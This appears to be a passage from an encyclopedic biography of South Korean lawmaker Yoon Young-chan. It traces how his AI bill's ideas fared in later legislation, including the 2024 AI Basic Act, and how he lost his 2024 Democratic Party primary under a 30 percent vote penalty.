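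Several of Yoon Young-chan's ideas had counterparts in the bill the subcommittee built on. Like his proposal, it defined high-risk AI by its effect on life, physical safety and fundamental rights, together with a list that included healthcare, energy supply, recruitment and loan decisions. It also required notice to users. But it grouped developers and deployers together as AI business operators, which BSA had asked lawmakers to avoid. It let companies ask the science minister whether their product was high-risk, whereas Yoon had planned a committee under the prime minister.

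Park So-young's summary of the merged bill mentions a national AI plan, "allow first, regulate later" and a legal basis for ethical principles, but not the rights to an explanation and to refuse. Shin & Kim's summary of Yoon Doo-hyun's bill also leaves out both rights, so they had probably been dropped or become minor. For users, that would have been the biggest loss, because a company's duty to be trustworthy is of limited use to someone who cannot ask why a decision went against them.

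BSA was no happier with the lighter approach. It had called the introduction of Yoon Young-chan's bill very encouraging, but in February 2023 it warned that binding legislation might be premature because the technology and policy were changing so fast. BSA may have praised the bill mainly to be polite to Yoon, whose office would read the comment. The release of ChatGPT in November 2022, between the two statements, had also made it harder to predict what an AI law would have to cover.

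The merged bill never became law. South Korean bills expire if they are still pending when an Assembly's term ends, and *AI Compliance and Governance* (2024), a guide by the law firm Hwawoo, records that the AI bill from 2022 had expired by the time the next Assembly was considering new ones.

### Which of these ideas are in the AI Basic Act?

The new Assembly passed the AI Basic Act on 26 December 2024, after Yoon had left parliament, and the act came into force on 22 January 2026. It combines 19 bills, all introduced after the 2024 election. Of the sponsors listed in Shin & Kim's *AI Basic Act Passes the National Assembly* (2024), only Min Hyung-bae had also sponsored one of the seven bills of 2023.

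The closest match to Yoon's bill is Article 28 of the Act, whose title the Korea Legislation Research Institute (2026) translates as "private-sector self-regulatory AI ethics committees". Article 33 of his bill had a committee of almost the same name. The introduction to CSET's *Framework Act on the Development of Artificial Intelligence and Establishment of Trust* (2025), an English translation of the Act, describes the law as encouraging such committees. That resembles Yoon's voluntary committees more than the compulsory ones he wanted in large companies.

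The Act also has articles on transparency, safety and the responsibilities of companies that work with "high-impact" AI, its term for much of what Yoon called high-risk. The procedure for confirming whether a system is high-impact looks more like Yoon Doo-hyun's bill. None of the Act's article titles mentions copyright, compensation or mediation.

These similarities do not show that anyone copied from Yoon. The European Commission had proposed an AI law in April 2021, seven months before his bill, that required a risk management system and human oversight for high-risk AI. Korean lawmakers could have taken both ideas from that proposal. Andrews, in *South Korea's AI Basic Act puts another AI governance regulation on the map*, sees some European influence in the Act's risk categories and its treatment of human oversight. Yoon's definition of high-risk AI does not identify him as a source either,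 because its wording became common. Chambers' *Latest Legislative Trends in Korea Regarding AI* finds the same references to life, physical safety and fundamental rights in most of the later bills.

A right to an explanation became law sooner, through privacy legislation. In March 2023, a month after the subcommittee approved the merged bill, an amendment to the Personal Information Protection Act let people ask for an explanation when a fully automated system processes their personal data and makes a decision that significantly affects their rights or duties. Unlike Yoon's version, this right applies whether or not the AI is high-risk. But because it covers only fully automated decisions, a bank could avoid it by having an employee actually make the final decision. Article 19 of Yoon's bill had no such limit.

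## Why did Yoon lose the party's nomination in 2024?

Moon's allies ran the Democratic Party when Yoon won his seat in 2020, but by 2024 Lee Jae-myung and his supporters ran it. Yoon was one of their best-known critics inside the party. On 6 March 2024 he lost the primary in Seongnam Jungwon to a lawmaker who backed Lee. The party had ranked Yoon among the bottom tenth of its lawmakers and therefore deducted 30 percent of his primary vote.

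### A Moon aide in Lee Jae-myung's party

Lee Jae-myung, a former mayor of Seongnam, narrowly lost the presidential election of March 2022 to Yoon Suk Yeol and then ran for party leader. That July, Yoon Young-chan announced that he would run for the Supreme Council, the party's executive body. He wanted to rebuild the party on the "principles" and "common sense" of Moon's time as its leader, according to Oh Ju-yeon in *Yoon Young-chan Announces Candidacy for Supreme Council Member*.

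By 22 August, party members everywhere outside the capital region had voted, and Yoon was last of the eight candidates for the council with 6.63 percent. He withdrew and asked his supporters to vote for Song Gap-seok, the only candidate from outside the capital region, saying the council needed someone to speak for the rest of the country. But four of the five candidates in winning positions were allies of Lee Jae-myung, and Na Ju-seok suggests in *A Bold Move Challenging the Pro-Moon Dominated Top Leadership* that Yoon's main aim was to keep one of them out. Yoon told reporters that he was throwing a stone at a prearranged result. Seongnam had not voted yet, but the count was a bad sign for Yoon, who would soon need party members to renominate him.

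Several of Moon's allies had wanted Lee Nak-yeon, Moon's former prime minister, to be the presidential candidate instead of Lee Jae-myung. *The Choice of 'Chinmun' is Lee Nak-yeon*, in The Asia Business Daily, shows that Kim Jong-min was among them in 2021. Yoon's ties to Lee Nak-yeon, who had rebuked him over the Kakao message in 2020, are less clear.

On 16 November 2023, five months before the general election, Yoon and fellow lawmakers Kim Jong-min, Lee Won-wook and Cho Eung-cheon formed a group called "Principles and Common Sense", a phrase Yoon had used in his campaign the year before. The group wanted the party to recover its moral standing after several scandals, tolerate disagreement and offer voters more than attacks on the government. It also wanted the party to break with Lee Jae-myung's most devoted supporters, known as the Gaeddal. The Asia Business Daily's *Democrats Face Internal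 Conflict Ahead of General Election* connects these demands with the party's reputation as a "bulletproof party", one that used its strength to protect its leader from prosecution. The four also complained that candidates were advertising their loyalty to Lee Jae-myung and campaigning to unseat his critics, and Yoon soon faced such candidates himself.

The day after the launch, Yoon said on the radio that he had never talked about leaving the party, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Yoon Young-chan "Leaving the Democratic Party?*. In December the group's demands became harder to meet. On 14 December, the morning after Kim Ki-hyun resigned as leader of the People Power Party, the four asked Lee Jae-myung to step down too and let a "unified emergency committee" lead the Democratic Party into the election. They argued that a leader who had to be in court up to three times a week could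 not run a campaign, and that a guilty verdict might come during it.

Lee Jae-myung's allies answered that he had won the leadership with 78 percent of the vote and that prosecutors had produced no evidence after hundreds of raids. Jeong Cheong-rae, a member of the Supreme Council, told the group to restrain itself because nobody could be nominated without the leader's official seal, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Bimyeong Faction Voices "Let's Transition to Integrated Emergency Committee*.

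### Why Yoon stayed

The group had announced that it would act together. On 9 January 2024 Cho gave Lee Jae-myung one more day to respond, which The Asia Business Daily's *The Opposition Innovation Group 'Principles and Common Sense'* describes as a final ultimatum from all four. On 10 January Kim, Lee Won-wook and Cho left to found a new party, but Yoon did not join them.

He had reportedly been undecided until that morning. One theory is that Yoon may have thought he could keep his constituency, Seongnam Jungwon, by staying, because Hyun Geun-taek, a supporter of Lee Jae-myung who was preparing to run there, had just become involved in a sexual harassment controversy. The Asia Business Daily's *Kim Jong-min, Lee Won-wook, Jo Eung-cheon Leave Democratic Party* reports that Kim Jong-min said he did not believe this was the reason. Kim's opinion deserves some weight, since he had just lost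 Yoon as a partner and had little motive to make excuses for him. Staying also fitted what Yoon had said in November. Still, the theory is plausible, because a lawmaker from one of the two big parties usually has a much better chance of re-election than one from a party that has not yet been founded.

Lee Nak-yeon left the day after the three lawmakers, saying that the Democratic Party had become a "one-person party", according to The Korea Times (2024). Yoon was now seeking renomination from a leader he had asked to resign four weeks earlier, and many of the people who agreed with him had left the party.

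### The 30 percent penalty

The Democratic Party scores its sitting lawmakers before a general election. Those in the bottom 20 percent may still run in a primary, but the party deducts part of their vote. The deduction had been 20 percent for all of them, but on 21 November 2023 the party's election planning team proposed raising it to 30 percent for the bottom 10 percent, to encourage incumbents to give up their "vested interests". Han Byung-do, another of Moon's former senior secretaries, helped present the plan, so Moon's former aides did not all take the same side.

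The idea behind the proposal was older than Yoon's group, though the timing looks suspicious because the proposal came five days after the group was launched. The Asia Business Daily's *Democratic Party Strengthens Reduction Rate to 30% for Incumbent Lawmakers* notes that a reform committee had suggested in August that the party penalise the bottom 30 percent of lawmakers and raise the deduction to 40 percent.

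The party's Central Committee approved the new rate on 7 December by 331 votes to 159. Committee members had to accept or reject it together with a separate proposal to give ordinary dues-paying members more influence in leadership elections, so the result does not show how many of the 331 wanted the heavier penalty. Critics called combining the two a trick, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Democrats Pass Party Charter Amendment to Reduce Delegate System*.

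The penalty removes 30 percent of a candidate's votes, which is different from subtracting 30 percentage points. Suppose that two candidates run and only one of them has the penalty. If that candidate wins 55 percent of the vote, the party counts 0.7 × 55 = 38.5 percent. The opponent keeps all of the remaining 45 percent and wins. To find the share *v* that the penalised candidate needs, set the reduced vote against everyone else's:

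0.7*v* > 100 − *v*, so *v* > 100 / 1.7 ≈ 58.8 percent.

Under the older 20 percent deduction, the same candidate would have needed about 55.6 percent. Korean newspapers call a bottom 10 percent ranking a "cutoff" because few politicians can expect to win a contested primary by almost 18 points.

Yoon announced on 20 February 2024 that the party had told him, without any specific explanation, that he was in the bottom 10% of its evaluation. He asked it to publish the qualitative part, which he thought must have decided his ranking. The Asia Business Daily's *Revealing on Their Own the Notification of Being in the Bottom 10%* quotes him asking whether the party's goal was to judge Yoon Suk Yeol's government or to complete Lee Jae-myung's "personal fiefdom". The Asia Business Daily's *Yoon Young-chan* reports that he said on the radio the next day that subjective scores counted for a lot, that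 the people who gave them were all supporters of Lee, and that the low ratings were a planned attempt to remove critics.

Lee Jae-myung replied that the party was applying rules it had set a year earlier, and that he did not know who was on the list. His spokesperson, Kwon Chil-seung, said the evaluation used the same system as four years before. He said the criteria included the questions lawmakers had asked in plenary sessions, their attendance, ratings by their colleagues and polls of voters in their districts. Kwon also said that only narrow margins separated the lawmakers, according to the Asia Business Daily's *Lee Jae-myung, Responding to 'Lower Notification' Backlash, Says "People Want Change"*.

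The defence is partly right, because the evaluation and the 20 percent deduction were not new. But the 30 percent rate that applied to Yoon was less than eleven weeks old when the notices went out. Kwon's remark about narrow margins also supports Yoon's case more than the party's. If the scores were that close, slightly lower marks from colleagues could have put a lawmaker with good attendance in the bottom 10 percent, though only the full scores would show whether this happened.

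### The primary in Seongnam Jungwon

Hyun Geun-taek had been the first challenger from Lee Jae-myung's side. Yoon said that Hyun had come to the constituency a year earlier and eaten watermelon to mock him and local party members. Lee's supporters use "watermelon" as an insult for Democrats they consider secretly conservative, because the fruit is red inside and red is the People Power Party's colour. Hyun gave up his candidacy in January.

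Lee Su-jin, a sitting lawmaker elected from the party's list instead of by a constituency, then entered the race. (Another Democratic lawmaker of the same name represented part of Dongjak, in Seoul.) By Yoon's account, she declared her candidacy suddenly and said she would "protect Lee Jae-myung's heart". If Yoon had stayed in the party because he expected Hyun's withdrawal to improve his chances, he lost that advantage within weeks.

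Lee Su-jin won the primary. The party announced results for 20 districts on 6 March, and seven sitting constituency lawmakers had lost, including Park Kwang-on, who had chaired the Science and ICT committee during the dispute over Kakao. The Asia Business Daily's *7 Incumbent Democratic Party District Members Eliminated Through Primary on 6th* confirms that Yoon had the 30 percent deduction, but gives no vote shares, which the party normally kept confidential.

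It is therefore unclear whether the penalty decided the result. Assuming a two-way race in which Lee Su-jin had no bonus or penalty, the deduction changed the outcome only if Yoon received between 50 and 58.8 percent of the vote. With less than half, he would have lost anyway.

### A purge or the members' choice?

Kim Seong-hwan, a Democratic Party lawmaker, said the primaries had shown who the party's real owners were. In his view, most members had judged the lawmakers who had acted against their wishes. Yoon and other critics of the leader thought the party had decided the outcome before anyone voted.

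Park Yong-jin's case is the best evidence for the critics, because he published his figures. He had run against Lee Jae-myung for both the presidential nomination and the party leadership, and the party put him in the bottom 10 percent too. In a runoff on 11 March against Jeong Bong-ju, an ally of Lee Jae-myung, Park won 51.79 percent among party members and 51.62 percent in the poll of local residents. He lost because of the penalty, and would have lost even at the old rate of 20 percent, which would have left him with about 41 percent against Jeong's 48. *Lee*, an article in The Asia Business Daily, also reports doubts about the company that had polled Park's district for the evaluation. The party had first rejected the company for its primary polls, then added it, allegedly under outside pressure, and finally dropped it.

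Park soon had a second chance, because the party cancelled Jeong's nomination over past remarks. It held another primary instead of giving the nomination to Park as runner-up. Votes from party members nationwide counted for 70 percent of the result, and votes from local members for 30 percent. Park still had his penalty, while his new opponent, Cho Su-jin, had a 25 percent bonus as a woman new to politics. If the party applied both to the candidates' votes, Park needed about 64 percent of the vote to win.

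He fell far short of it. The Asia Business Daily's *Park Yong-jin Finally Defeated in Seoul Gangbuk By-election* reports that Lee Jae-myung disclosed at a rally that Park had received 46.25 percent from local members and 23.15 percent from members nationwide. Park would therefore have lost this primary even without a penalty, which supports Kim Seong-hwan's view that members had turned against the leader's critics. But the leadership had chosen the rule that let members from elsewhere outvote the district, and some of Park's supporters may not have voted because the contest looked hopeless.

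Other penalised lawmakers also lost their primaries or left the party. Kim Han-jung, who had the same 30 percent deduction as Yoon, lost on the same day. He had complained that the party's review of his rating was only a formality, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Notification of Bottom 10% Kim Han-jung*. Song Gap-seok, whom Yoon had supported in 2022, had also disclosed a low rating, and he lost on 12 March, according to The Asia Business Daily's *'Scream' Song Gap-seok and 'Pro- Moon' Do Jong-hwan Face Defeat*. Kim Young-joo, a deputy speaker of the National Assembly, left the party over her rating instead of running in a primary.

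The known names are a poor sample for judging whether the evaluators picked out critics, because the party did not publish the list and a loyal lawmaker with a low rating had good reason to keep quiet about it. Some of the primaries also went against the leader's side, which suggests that the leadership did not control every result. Kim Ui-gyeom, an ally of Lee Jae-myung, lost in Gunsan to a lawmaker known as a critic, and in Seoul a sitting lawmaker defeated one of Lee's lawyers.

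Both members and residents preferred Park in his first defeat, so "the members' choice" describes that result poorly. The phrase may fit Yoon's defeat better. He had little support among party members in 2022, had since asked their leader to resign, and was running in the city where that leader had been mayor. He could easily have lost an equal contest, but the party penalized him and withheld the scores and votes that would have shown whether the penalty changed the result.

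Yoon had warned in February that nominations like these could lead to a historic defeat. The Democratic Party won the April general election by a wide margin. Yoon left parliament at the end of May, and English-language sources record little of his public activity from then until December 2026.
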